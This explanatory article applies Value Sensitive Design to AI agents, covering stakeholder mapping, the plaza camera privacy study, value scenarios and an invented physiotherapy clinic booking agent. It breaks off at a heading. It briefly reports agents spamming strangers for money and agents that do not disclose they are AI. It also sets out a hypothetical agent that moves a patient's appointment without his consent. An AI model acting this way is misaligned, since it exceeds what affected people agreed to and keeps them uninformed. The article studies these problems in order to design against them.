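# Value Sensitive Design for AI agents: finding out who is affected and which values are at stake

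## What Value Sensitive Design is, and what an AI agent adds

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) is a method for designing technology in which human values, especially moral ones, count as design criteria from the start, alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness. Batya Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, began it in the 1990s and has since developed it with various colleagues. Most of the early projects involved information technology, such as web browsers, office displays and simulations for city planning. Researchers have since applied the method to wind farms and wastewater treatment.

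Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what it implies for moral action. Friedman introduced the name in a mid-1990s article in the magazine *Interactions*. The US National Science Foundation funded workshops in 1999 and 2000 that helped a research community form. The method also borrowed techniques from neighbouring fields, including Participatory Design, which has roots in 1970s workplace politics and involves the people who will use a system in designing it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, report that a Google Scholar search for the method's name in October 2017 returned more than 3,500 works.

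*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines value broadly as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. It also lists thirteen values that designers often encounter. The working definition in Friedman and Hendry's book keeps that breadth but adds a focus on ethics and morality. Friedman doesn't restrict the term to moral values because personal and conventional matters can turn into moral ones. For example, wearing a bathrobe is a personal choice, but many people would find it disrespectful at a dignitary's funeral.

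Some moral philosophers find the definition underspecified because it does not commit a designer to any ethical theory. Researchers who start from particular cultures or communities find that it assumes too much universality. Friedman and Hendry let each project choose its ethical framework. This keeps the method flexible, but it also means that two competent teams can apply it to the same product and disagree about what matters.

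### Three kinds of investigation

VSD divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who is affected, which values are at stake and what the words for those values mean. Defining a word like "trust" takes effort. Engineers often use it for a system that performs as expected, but Friedman and two co-authors used it for a relationship between people, in which I trust you if you could harm me and I believe you would not. Until a team decides which meaning it intends, it cannot tell whether its design supports trust.

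An empirical investigation is a study of people, using interviews, surveys, observation, experiments or any other social science method. It can show how people rank competing values, or whether they do what they say they do. A technical investigation is a study of the technology itself. Designers either examine how an existing product helps or hinders a value, or build something new to support one. For instance, some office video systems show colleagues a blurred picture of the room and others a sharp one, and the sharpness of the picture affects the balance between one person's privacy and the group's awareness of who is around.

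A project can start with any of the three, as long as the results of each feed the others. One example is a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, which Friedman and Hendry describe as the first to use all three in earnest. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors so nor sought their consent. In a Harris poll of the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to get their consent. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others set out to support informed consent in the browser.

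They started with the concept. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they split informed consent into five parts:

- Disclosure: the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- Comprehension: the person interprets that information correctly.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the person.
- Competence: the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
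- Agreement: the person has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten used these criteria to evaluate five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Cookies had become more visible and easier to refuse, but six problems remained. A newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as in 1995. When a browser displayed information about a cookie, it left out the potential harms and benefits, which a person needs to know to consent. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

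The team then rebuilt part of Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third parties and green for the rest, and users could click the entry to manage that cookie on the spot. Evaluations during this work showed that requests for consent can themselves undermine consent, a problem the five-part definition had missed. People who are asked many trivial questions may be numb by the time an important one arrives, and if the interruptions become a nuisance, they accept or decline by rote. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires the browser to meet the other five without unduly diverting users from their task.

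Here a philosophical definition guided the software, and testing the software corrected the definition. This is good evidence that the loop can work, but weaker evidence that the result helped anyone, because Friedman and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept and give no figures on whether people who used the redesigned browser understood more or chose better.

### What a design decides and what its users decide

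Value Sensitive Design takes what Friedman and colleagues call an interactional view of technology. The properties of a design make some values easier to realise and others harder, and the rest depends on the goals of the people who use it. This view rejects both the idea that designers can fix a value in a product once and for all and the idea that society alone determines what a product does. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver, which turns screws well and can serve as a pry bar or a weeding tool, but makes a poor pillow. They also describe an online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail, which readily supports accountability within an organisation but makes privacy difficult. Staff can still keep a doctor's visit private by entering it under a vague title, but this takes effort.

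If that view is right, features are worth arguing about before release, and a design team should still expect surprises afterwards. The team may also conclude that it should not build anything. Friedman and Hendry imagine a team that examines electronic voting machines that lack a reliable chain of custody and recommends going back to the mechanical, paper-based system.

VSD also considers the values of people other than a system's users. A direct stakeholder is a person or organisation that interacts with the system or its output. An indirect stakeholder is anyone else affected by the system's use. Designers of computerised medical records, for instance, often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. Identifying both groups properly requires its own procedure, and AI agents add to the list of stakeholders.

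### What an AI agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's government acknowledges this in a framework quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), and instead lists some common features: a degree of independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also did not choose a single definition for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents. They included a product if it could work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change its environment through software tools, and handle underspecified instructions. For design purposes, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf by acting in software or in the world, with few checks along the way.

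*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how a conversational assistant and an agent handle a request to fix a software bug. The assistant returns a patch for the user to inspect, while the agent reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and commits the result under the user's credentials. A chatbot that misreads a request gives the user a poor answer, but an agent that misreads one can open files the user had not meant to share, use up an allowance the user cannot top up, or permanently erase work.

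Some agents are social, such as companion apps and care robots, which keep people company or look after them. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wrote a story about parents who order a nanny robot for their baby and have to pick its personality, skin colour and gender. Other agents are collaborative and do work such as answering mail, editing files or making bookings. An agent can be both, since a care robot that reminds someone to take a pill is also doing a job. The distinction still helps in deciding where to look for problems. Much depends on the contact itself when an agent is social, for example on whether a lonely person comes to rely on it, and on what the agent does out of its user's sight when it is collaborative.

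### Acting on people who never chose the agent

VSD researchers took an early interest in agents. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed that evaluations of software agents, then a new research area, should cover the user's autonomy as well as qualities like competence and reliability. In May 2013, Friedman presented the whole VSD method to agent researchers in an invited conference talk, *Agents of Value*. Friedman argued that because agents act on behalf of others, they have to take account of what those others consider important in life to act effectively and ethically.

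That is a duty towards the person the agent serves. But the methods she recommended to the audience included analysing direct and indirect stakeholders, which brings in everyone else, and they account for much of the difficulty with today's agents. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent acts between the instruction and the outcome, so it can realise or violate a value while the user is away. On the interactional view, people's goals in using a thing help to determine its effects. A screwdriver does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas an agent can take a dozen steps after its user has left. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or an AI. In a chain of agents, the person who wanted something can be several steps removed from the person who receives the result.

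Some of those recipients never asked for anything. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reported in September that agents from a platform called iLands were doing useless tasks and then begging for money by email. The same month Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a post on his computer security blog, published two emails he had received. The sender of the first claimed to be an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. The email listed three rules: the agent must not pass itself off as its operator, must not fake documents or get around identity checks, and must not pretend to be human to anyone who sincerely wants to know. The third rule protects a recipient who thinks to ask, but none of the rules covers whether a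 stranger wants the email. The only evidence for this backstory is the email itself, but somebody's system did send it, and Schneier had no part in setting that system up.

These are anecdotes, but the Index gives a wider view. Staufer and colleagues identified six products out of 30 that, once deployed, can start work in response to an event such as a new email, with no human involved while the task runs. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented default of disclosing that the agent is an AI. They conclude that most agents do not disclose it, which goes a little further than the evidence. They worked from public documents up to the end of 2025 and some correspondence with developers, but did not test the products' behaviour, and a product can carry a notice that nobody documented. They add that on business platforms, the company that deploys the agent is generally the one obliged to inform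 people.

### The clinic agent

In an invented example, a physiotherapy clinic has an owner, four therapists and one receptionist, who cannot keep up with the mail. The owner sets up an AI agent to answer it and book appointments. Each new message starts the agent, at any hour.

The agent can read the appointment calendar, every patient's contact details and booking history, and the clinic's shared mailbox, including years of old threads. It has no access to the therapists' treatment notes, but it can still see medical information in the mailbox, because patients describe their injuries in their emails and referral letters arrive as attachments.

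The AI agent writes to patients, people seeking a first appointment, relatives arranging visits for someone else, doctors' practices that refer patients, and insurers that want attendance confirmed. The messages come from the clinic's usual address, and the owner has not yet decided whether they should mention that an AI wrote them.

The agent does not need approval to answer questions about prices and opening hours, book free slots, move or cancel an appointment on request, send reminders, or offer a cancelled slot to people on the waiting list. It has to leave complaints, refunds and medical questions to the receptionist. But the agent also decides which kind of request each message is, so if it mistakes a medical question for a booking request, it replies before anyone at the clinic has seen the message. Suppose a woman writes at eleven at night that her father's knee has swollen since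 Tuesday and asks whether he could come in sooner. The agent finds a gap on Thursday, moves his appointment there and confirms within a minute, although the father himself has not written to anybody. The receptionist may read the exchange in the morning.

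## Listing who uses the agent and who is affected without using it

In the clinic example, an AI agent moved the appointment of a man who had never written to it. VSD uses direct and indirect stakeholder analysis to find people like him before a system goes into use. According to *Methods*, a University of Washington teaching text, students can start this analysis in a short brainstorming session. A larger project would also involve searching research, the press and online message boards, and perhaps conducting interviews.

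### Drawing up the list

A team first has to decide what it means by "the system". The worked example in *Methods* is a set of electronic health records that doctors, nurses, insurers, researchers and regulators can open but patients cannot. Insurers are direct stakeholders there because they use the records for billing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower example, an AI tool that helps physicians write clinical notes. Insurers are indirect stakeholders in that tool, along with patients, families, caregivers and hospital administrators. Both lists are correct because a tool that writes notes and an archive that stores them are different systems. A team that switches between them partway through will misclassify stakeholders.

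The list names roles rather than individual people. A doctor who falls ill becomes a patient, and in the health records example that makes her an indirect stakeholder. A person can also hold two roles at once. An urban planner who runs UrbanSim, a simulation of how a city region will grow, may also live in that region. Friedman and colleagues point out in their 2006 overview chapter that this planner is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one at home. This is one reason they are careful with personas. A persona is an invented individual who usually stands for a single group of users, but they let one persona belong to several groups.

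The team then labels each role "direct" or "indirect" and subdivides any role whose members stand to gain or lose different things. In the health records example, awkward cases include a patient who is an adolescent or blind, or a relative who needs the record in an emergency. Friedman and colleagues report in their 2017 survey of methods that working through such cases often improves the analysis.

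Direct stakeholders are usually easier to find than indirect ones. *Methods* describes two recurring roles among indirect stakeholders. A bystander encounters the technology unexpectedly, like a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture. A data subject is someone a system collects data about, like a driver whose number plate a police camera reads. An agent with access to a mailbox has many data subjects, because old emails are full of other people's names.

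The list of stakeholders needs a separate column for power. Friedman and colleagues describe an organisation's power structure as often "orthogonal" to the split between direct and indirect stakeholders, so knowing whether someone uses a system does not reveal how much power they hold. A worker on an assembly line may operate a system all day without any control over its use, while the manager who bought it may never touch it. The 2017 survey concludes that workers like this need a way to contribute ideas and concerns with as little risk to themselves as possible.

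The first version of the list comes from thinking through who might be affected, and the survey recommends confirming or correcting it by studying people. It also recommends writing down as many indirect groups as possible, then choosing among them as a separate step. The list has no clear stopping point. Friedman and colleagues concede that in some designs every human could probably be called an indirect stakeholder, and Ziems and colleagues write that naming them all "can seem like an intractable problem".

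AI also involves people who contribute before anyone uses the system. Ziems and colleagues include the workers who label training data and the people whose writing went into it, many of them without knowing. VSD defines groups by who uses a system and who feels the effects of that use, so these people fit neither category well. A company that trains its own model should still list them, because it decides how to treat them. A clinic that buys a finished agent has much less influence over how they are treated, and could give that as its reason for leaving them out.

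### The people on the plaza

The standard example of an indirect group that designers could easily have missed comes from a study of office windows. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) wanted to know whether a live picture of the outdoors could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. They mounted a high-definition camera on top of a university building, overlooking a plaza with a fountain. In an office just below, they covered the window with a 50-inch screen that showed the same view in real time. They tested the screen's effects on people in the office and also considered who else the installation affected, including everyone who crossed the plaza.

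The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by in the plaza. Respondents read on the survey form that a screen in someone's office was showing the area live and that faces were recognisable. About half (53%) were surprised, but only 22% called the display a violation of their privacy. Showing the picture in an office with a window in the same building was "not all right" for 24%, while 47% objected to showing it in an off-campus apartment half a mile away. Greater distance made little difference, with 46% objecting to an apartment in Tokyo and 43% to millions of homes across the globe. In total, 55% objected to at least one of the seven settings on the form.

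Women objected more than men in all seven settings. They were also more likely to see a violation of privacy (27% versus 17%) and to find the display troubling (31% versus 17%).

The researchers then interviewed 120 people, half of them women, in four groups of 30. The "Watched" were people in the plaza. The "Watchers" sat in the office with the screen. The other two groups sat in the same office, one with the real window and one with a closed curtain, and had to imagine the screen. The table shows the percentage of Watchers and Watched who answered "not all right". Each column represents 15 people.

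| Where the picture appears | Men, office | Women, office | Men, plaza | Women, plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Office without a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 13 | 29 |
| Apartment half a mile away | 0 | 53 | 21 | 47 |
| Apartment in Tokyo | 0 | 53 | 27 | 50 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 47 | 27 | 50 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 40 | 27 | 57 |
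| Millions of homes across the globe | 0 | 47 | 40 | 50 |
| Any recording of the picture | 53 | 79 | 60 | 93 |

Men at the screen hardly objected to any of the seven settings, while men in the plaza objected significantly more often (p = .014, meaning that if location made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 14 times in 1,000). Women objected about as often in either place.

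The men who only imagined the screen answered much like the men in the plaza. The men's concern therefore dropped only when they actually had the screen in front of them, so a team that asks people to imagine being users could miss the effect.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and carry that concern into whatever role they are in. The reasons people gave only partly support this. Women at the screen appealed to informed consent in 61% of their objections, to psychological welfare in 8% and to physical welfare in none. These numbers were too small for a statistical test.

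There are other reasons for caution. With 15 people in a column, a few individuals account for the contrast between the two groups of men. The contrast also disappears when the men were asked directly whether the display violates privacy, as 23% of those in the office and 21% of those in the plaza said yes. Nine in ten interviewees were between 18 and 25, and all came from around one campus. The researchers accept that asking about privacy may have prompted concern about it, so the figures may be an upper bound.

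Even so, the study gives a team two reasons to list affected people carefully. A team that had asked only the men at the screen would have heard almost no objection to showing the picture anywhere. A single entry for "passers-by" would have hidden the difference between men and women. The evidence for that difference is much stronger, because it also appears among the 750 people in the survey. Researchers were not looking for such differences at the time. The study's team reviewed 1,574 papers on human–computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical results on privacy, none of which analysed them by sex.

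### Switching roles, and the bus drivers

One person can also speak as both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) studied phone software that lets parents monitor their teenagers. Besides parents and teenagers, they counted as stakeholders the teenagers' friends, whom the software may monitor without their knowledge. They interviewed nine pairs of parents and teenagers. According to the 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues, participants first took a direct role, such as the parent of a teenager who uses the application, and then an indirect one, such as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it.

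This is an easy way to get a user to notice a bystander. But the plaza study suggests a limit, because men who imagined having the screen answered differently from men who had it. Likewise, a parent who imagines using the software may show more concern for other people's children than one who already depends on it.

Other people are overlooked because everyone thinks of them as part of the service. OneBusAway is an information system for public transport riders, and its designers' stakeholder analysis identified bus drivers as a key indirect group. Watkins (2011) found in a dissertation that real-time information on a phone shortens riders' perceived and actual waits. But the same information also shows when a bus is late, and the driver is the one who meets the passengers. The dissertation therefore assesses further tools from the driver's side as well as the rider's. *Beyond Context-Sensitive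 Solutions* (Watkins, Ferris and colleagues, 2013) explains that the team needed VSD because transport designers' existing practice of respecting community values typically focused on a project's surroundings and gave less thought to the people a solution would affect.

### Is the reader of an agent's email a user?

Direct and indirect stakeholders were easy to tell apart on the plaza because the picture went only to the office. An agent's output goes to other people, often addressed to them by name, and VSD's own definitions can classify these people differently. Friedman and colleagues (2006) define anyone who interacts with a system's output as a direct stakeholder. Their 2017 survey counts affected people as indirect stakeholders if they "never or rarely" interact with the system as end-users.

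A patient might get an email from the clinic's agent and reply. She reads and answers the system's output, so she is a direct stakeholder by the 2006 wording. But she did not set the agent up, has no account and cannot change its instructions, so she is hardly an end-user and is probably an indirect stakeholder by the 2017 wording. This is uncertain, because her message is the request that starts the agent, which makes her its user by the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. If she writes every week, "rarely" does not fit her either.

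If the team counts the patient as a direct stakeholder, it will test the agent's messages on patients to find out whether they understand them, can correct a wrong booking and realise that an AI is writing. Most research on human–computer interaction concerns direct stakeholders, so there are plenty of methods for this. People commonly call direct stakeholders "users", but that word suggests someone who chose a product and can stop using it. Under this usage, the strangers whom iLands agents emailed to beg for money were users of iLands. A survey of "user satisfaction" at the clinic could also mix the owner, who picked the agent, with patients who had no choice.

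A person may receive messages from an agent that she didn't choose. Listing her as an indirect stakeholder reminds the team of this, and it will probably think about her privacy and consent. But the same category includes people who will never read anything from the agent, such as someone named in a ten-year-old email. The team could study the agent's effects on the person receiving messages at length without checking whether she can understand them.

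The father with the swollen knee is an indirect stakeholder while only his daughter is writing to the agent. When the agent sends him a reminder on Thursday morning and he reads it, he becomes a direct stakeholder by the 2006 wording. Reading one message is enough to change his label, but his position is the same as before, since his appointment was still moved without anyone asking him.

For agents, the 2006 wording is the better default because it includes everyone who corresponds with the agent in the tests. It needs a separate entry for whether each person could keep the agent out of their affairs and still get what they came for. The plaza survey suggests that this matters to people. Of the 165 respondents who saw a violation of privacy, only 36% said it would still be one if a big sign announced the camera. A sign tells people about the camera and lets them walk another way. As one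 interviewee said, "I can choose to avoid this place". But avoidance also has to be practical. A patient who would prefer not to deal with an AI can avoid the clinic's agent only if a person answers the phone.

*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) follows the narrower idea of a direct stakeholder. It reports a study of 18 designers who used generative AI to think up new AI products. Before the study, the researchers drew up a table of the parties involved, based on published work and not on data, and used it to choose values for a pilot exercise and to write interview questions. The table lists designers and their company as direct parties, and the AI's developers and the people who will use the products designed with its help as indirect parties. It gives one or more values for each party, with a definition,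 a benefit, a harm and a tension for each value.

It is reasonable to call the users of those products indirect stakeholders, even though they do, in a sense, handle the tool's output every day. A designer can reject a bad suggestion from the AI before it reaches them, whereas the clinic's agent deals with patients directly.

The table also shows how a team can end up focusing on the people closest to a tool. Seven of its ten rows concern the direct parties, and five of those concern designers alone. It omits people affected by a product without using it and has no column for power or the ability to refuse. The table is good enough for preparing interviews with designers, and Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues state that their study was not a formal VSD process. A team that copied the format for an agent would have to add those people and columns.

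### The clinic's table

The owner and the receptionist start with a week of the clinic's mail. They write down the role of every sender, then the role of everyone mentioned in a message, and then ask who competes for the same appointments but never writes. The therapists never correspond with the agent, but they count as direct stakeholders because they work from the calendar it fills, which is part of its output. The receptionist is also a patient of one of the therapists and so belongs in two rows.

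Since nobody has yet talked to a patient, an insurer or a referring doctor, most of the entries are guesses.

| Role | Type | How the agent affects them | Able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Direct | Gets the mail answered; is responsible for mistakes | Yes, can switch the agent off |
| Receptionist | Direct | Has less routine mail, but has to sort out wrong bookings | No, the owner decides |
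| Therapists | Direct, through the calendar | May find a different working day in the morning | No, though they can complain to the owner |
| Patients who write | Direct | Get fast replies at any hour; may describe an injury to an AI without knowing it | Only by phoning, and only if they know that an AI answers the mail |
| People seeking a first appointment | Direct | Get a quick answer; the agent has no booking history to check a request against | Yes, can try another clinic, if they know |
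| People on the waiting list | Direct | Get offers of cancelled slots; may lose one by reading it late | Can ignore an offer, but then have to keep waiting |
| Relatives who arrange visits | Direct | Can settle a visit at night; may agree to a time that does not suit the patient | Only by phoning, as above |
| Patients whose relatives write for them | Indirect, until the agent writes to them | May have an appointment moved without a word from them | No |
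| Referring doctors' practices | Direct | Get replies from the agent, which can read their letters about patients | In part, by sending letters on paper |
| Insurers | Direct | Get confirmations of attendance that no person has checked | Yes, can insist on a signature from the staff |
| Patients who only phone | Indirect | Lose slots that come free at night to people who write | No |
| People named in old emails | Indirect | The agent can read what others wrote about them | No, they do not know that it exists |

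## Finding people who are not involved yet but may be later

The clinic's table lists people whom the agent affects now. Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders more widely, as those who "are or will be" significantly implicated by a technology, including future generations. One of their examples is a student with photographs on Facebook, whose future child may be curious about them. They class that child as a direct stakeholder, "albeit in the future". So a future stakeholder is someone who may later use a system or feel its effects, but does neither now.

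With AI agents, people can take on a new role later in at least four ways:

- Taking up the agent: a company buys a coding agent for its programmers, and a year later the accountants are using it to rewrite their spreadsheets.
- Moving from affected to user: a care robot films a woman whenever she visits her father. Then the care home gives her an account, and she can tell the robot when to wake him.
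- Being reached when use spreads: a few diners let agents book their tables, and nobody else notices. Once most diners do it, the agents take every good table within seconds, and people who phone find nothing left.
- Being too young or unborn: parents let a household agent keep every message it handles, including years of worry about their toddler. The child grows up with a record she has never seen.

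Some of these people are easier to find than others. The accountants already work in the building, so a team can interview them before they start using the agent. The woman who visits her father is already listed as an indirect stakeholder, and only her role will change. Sometimes the designers decide on that change themselves. In the health records example in *Methods*, patients become direct stakeholders as soon as the system gives them access, while their relatives stay indirect. The diners who phone also exist already, but nobody can tell which of them will lose out until it is clear how widely the agents have spread. A child who is unborn or very young is the only one the team cannot ask.

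Some people will use an agent for purposes its designers did not intend. Friedman and Hendry call these "nontargeted" roles and give the example of a trusted insider who becomes a thief. With an agent that acts on email, this could be a patient who discovers which wording gets other people's appointments moved. Others become involved because they are nearby when something goes wrong. Friedman and Hendry describe a blind jogger who runs alone on a public track, with a headset that tells him whether he is in his lane. If he veers off, the sighted joggers around him have to decide whether and how to help. A pedestrian who finds a delivery robot stuck on a kerb faces a similar decision.

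### Writing a value scenario

A value scenario is a short story about people using a technology, written to bring out its effects on all stakeholders, over time and at scale. Designers had long written scenarios about a user and a feature. In 2007, Nathan, Klasnja and Friedman extended the form with two examples, one about avoiding crime while navigating a city and the other about social robots. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues lists six things for the writer to emphasise: direct and indirect stakeholders, key values, widespread use, indirect impacts, longer-term use and systemic effects. A story can stress some of these more than others.

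*Methods* describes how to write a story about an invented technology. The writer gives the protagonist a background and a goal, adds obstacles, and ends with a resolution, which may be unhappy. Fifty to 200 words can be enough.

Czeskis and colleagues wrote about 20 value scenarios before they designed their study of parents and teenagers. In one of them, "One Dad's Dilemma", a widower, Paul, trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben. Paul's colleague Betty boasts that her husband has secretly installed an app, PhoneTracker, on their daughter's phone, and says that any parent who doesn't use such a tool is negligent. Paul is appalled, but eventually installs it too. Over several months he finds nothing wrong with Ben's stories, but he learns a lot about Ben's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether he is spying on Jon as well. Then Ben catches him spying, throws the phone away and stops talking to him.

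The story illustrates all six emphases. Paul and Ben are direct stakeholders, and Jon and his parents are indirect ones. The values are trust, respect and privacy. Betty's remark shows how widespread use affects a parent who has not started using the app, and what Paul learns about Jon is an indirect impact. The damage to the family takes months to appear. The systemic effect is a new idea of what a good parent does. When the story opens, Paul is a future stakeholder who would not be on a list of PhoneTracker's current users, and he later starts using the app because other people do.

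A scenario can also overlook the interests of people who appear in it. *Methods* reprints a shortened one from the same study, about an app called uSafe that stores a user's messages and photographs for six months and releases them only under a warrant. A teenager, Naomi, is frightened by a man who stares at her on a bus and gets off at her stop. Her mother sees uSafe on the news, Naomi likes it, and the story ends. If Naomi had photographed the man, who had not openly threatened her, his picture would have been stored on a server that neither he nor Naomi could access. The story leaves out what happens to him, and it reads rather like an advertisement. Rewriting a scenario from the position of its least sympathetic character is an easy way to check for such omissions.

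Affected people can write the stories too. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who deal with them, to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. According to Friedman and colleagues, one young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking makes a "weirdo" less likely to pick her up, a benefit that doesn't require a working phone. One young man wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who calls the police about a crime might be beaten up later for "snitching". A design team would probably not have thought of this benefit or this risk. In a separate technique, participants complete unfinished stories.

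A value scenario is invented, no matter who writes it, so it can suggest people to add to the list of stakeholders but is not evidence that they will be affected.

### Cards and tokens

Writing a story takes some skill, and a team tends to write about people it already has in mind. Two other tools are more structured. The first, *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024), is a free, downloadable deck of 42 prompts. Each card has a title, a picture and a short design activity. The deck began in 2011 with 32 cards in four suits, which were stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The current edition adds a fifth suit for problems that outlast a lifetime, and some cards now give whales or oceans as examples of stakeholders.

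A practitioners' guide with the same title, *Envisioning Cards*, recommends drawing a card at random, doing its activity until the team makes some progress, and then drawing another. The team also picks out the cards that matter most to its project and keeps them on display. A clinic that drew "Changing Hands", a card in the stakeholder suit, could ask who would control the agent if the owner sold the business. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a related toolkit for AI products, which sets values beside potential harms.

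The cards still leave the thinking to whoever is in the room. Yoo (2018), in *Stakeholder Tokens*, brings other people in and asks them directly who is missing. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draft a list of stakeholders and choose a few groups to invite. They can favour prominent groups, or under-represented ones if they are looking for hidden stakeholders.
2. They prepare 10 to 20 small objects, such as wooden dolls, plain enough not to suggest a gender, race or age.
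3. Participants write a label for every stakeholder they can think of. The researchers ask who is important, who else would care, and whether anyone is left out.
4. Participants attach the labels to the tokens.
5. They arrange the tokens on a large sheet of paper, draw the relationships between them, and may act out a short scene.

Yoo tried this in 2016 with 27 people in Washington State, where doctors may prescribe a lethal dose to terminally ill patients who ask for it. Fifteen worked in medical institutions and 12 volunteered for organisations that counsel the dying. Each named between 8 and 17 stakeholders, which Yoo sorted into 21 broad categories. They included groups that are easy to forget, such as morticians, medical examiners, artists and "shifting generations". Participants tended to divide their tokens into core and peripheral stakeholders rather than direct and indirect ones.

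These results are preliminary, and Yoo did not compare the tokens with an ordinary brainstorming session. The 27 participants were experienced, and they might have thought of the morticians without the tokens if they had simply been asked who was left out. Patients and their families, who have the most at stake, did not take part. Yoo considered them more vulnerable and left them for a possible later study. That was defensible given the subject, but the resulting map shows only how professionals and volunteers see the matter.

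### Problems that outlast a lifetime

Friedman and Nathan proposed multi-lifespan design in 2010 for problems that people are unlikely to solve within one lifetime. Friedman and colleagues give the examples of healing after a genocide and regrowing an old forest. Technology for such problems has to survive changes of equipment, staff and government, and still make sense to people who were not born when the work began. The main project, Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, concerns interviews about the international court that tried leaders of the 1994 genocide. Its researchers, from the United States and Canada, worked with Rwandan counsellors and interpreters and with a Quaker organisation that brings survivors and perpetrators together.

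Few agents need all of this. A booking agent will probably be obsolete within a few years, although its records may not be. The approach makes more sense for an agent that keeps a family's papers or a companion that talks to a child for a decade.

### Asking people who cannot answer

VSD relies heavily on asking people what they value, but a team cannot interview people who do not exist yet or whom it cannot yet identify. The team can still list them as future stakeholders, because a row in the table needs only a role and a likely effect. Writing down what those people will care about is harder.

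One way to represent people who are not involved yet is to appoint an advocate. Friedman and colleagues recommend advocates for people who lack the technical, cognitive or physical competence to take part, if nobody from their group can represent the group. An advocate for people not yet born can argue with some confidence that they will not want to be injured or misdescribed, but can only guess whether they will mind an agent knowing about their childhood illnesses. Unlike living clients, they also can't dismiss an advocate who misrepresents them.

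A proxy is a living person who resembles the missing one and speaks from experience. A teenager whose parents posted her childhood online could stand in for the toddler in the household agent's records. Her experience makes her answers better evidence than an advocate's guess. But she grew up with different technology, and the plaza study suggested that even a small difference in position can change people's answers.

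A team that doesn't know who will be affected later can also build a system that is easy to change. The programmers of UrbanSim, a city simulation, designed its architecture so that they could add indicators when new concerns came up. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that any system that releases information should have a way to turn the release off, and that people should be able to trust that it is off. With an agent, this only helps from then on, since an email cannot be unsent. Flexibility also makes it easier to affect more people. If the owner of a clinic can connect the agent to another mailbox in a minute, she can add a few hundred stakeholders in that minute.

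It is also not obvious which options a team should keep open. Deleting old messages looks like the cautious choice for the household agent, but in the Rwandan project, deletion would destroy what later generations may most want to have. To choose between deleting and keeping, a team must first judge what the people affected later will value.

The last approach is to repeat the stakeholder mapping. Friedman and Hendry accept that no procedure guarantees a complete list, and they expect new stakeholders to emerge as a project's investigations continue. Each round can add people who have become identifiable since the previous one, partly through evidence from the agent in use. But the first people harmed will usually be identified only after the harm has happened.

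Values can change between rounds too. Wildt and Schweizer built scenarios of such change for digital voice assistants and gene drive organisms, which are engineered to spread a gene through a wild population. They used cross-impact balances, a technique in which analysts judge how far each possible development would promote or hinder the others and then look for combinations that are consistent. They found the technique particularly useful for learning and for explaining how values change, a more modest use than predicting them. A team could use it to work out which changes to watch for.

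Most of an agent's future stakeholders are already alive, and repeated mapping is the best of these methods for finding them. A team can rely only on advocates, imperfect proxies and its own restraint to account for people who are not yet born.

### The clinic in five years

The owner and the receptionist write a value scenario set five years from now:

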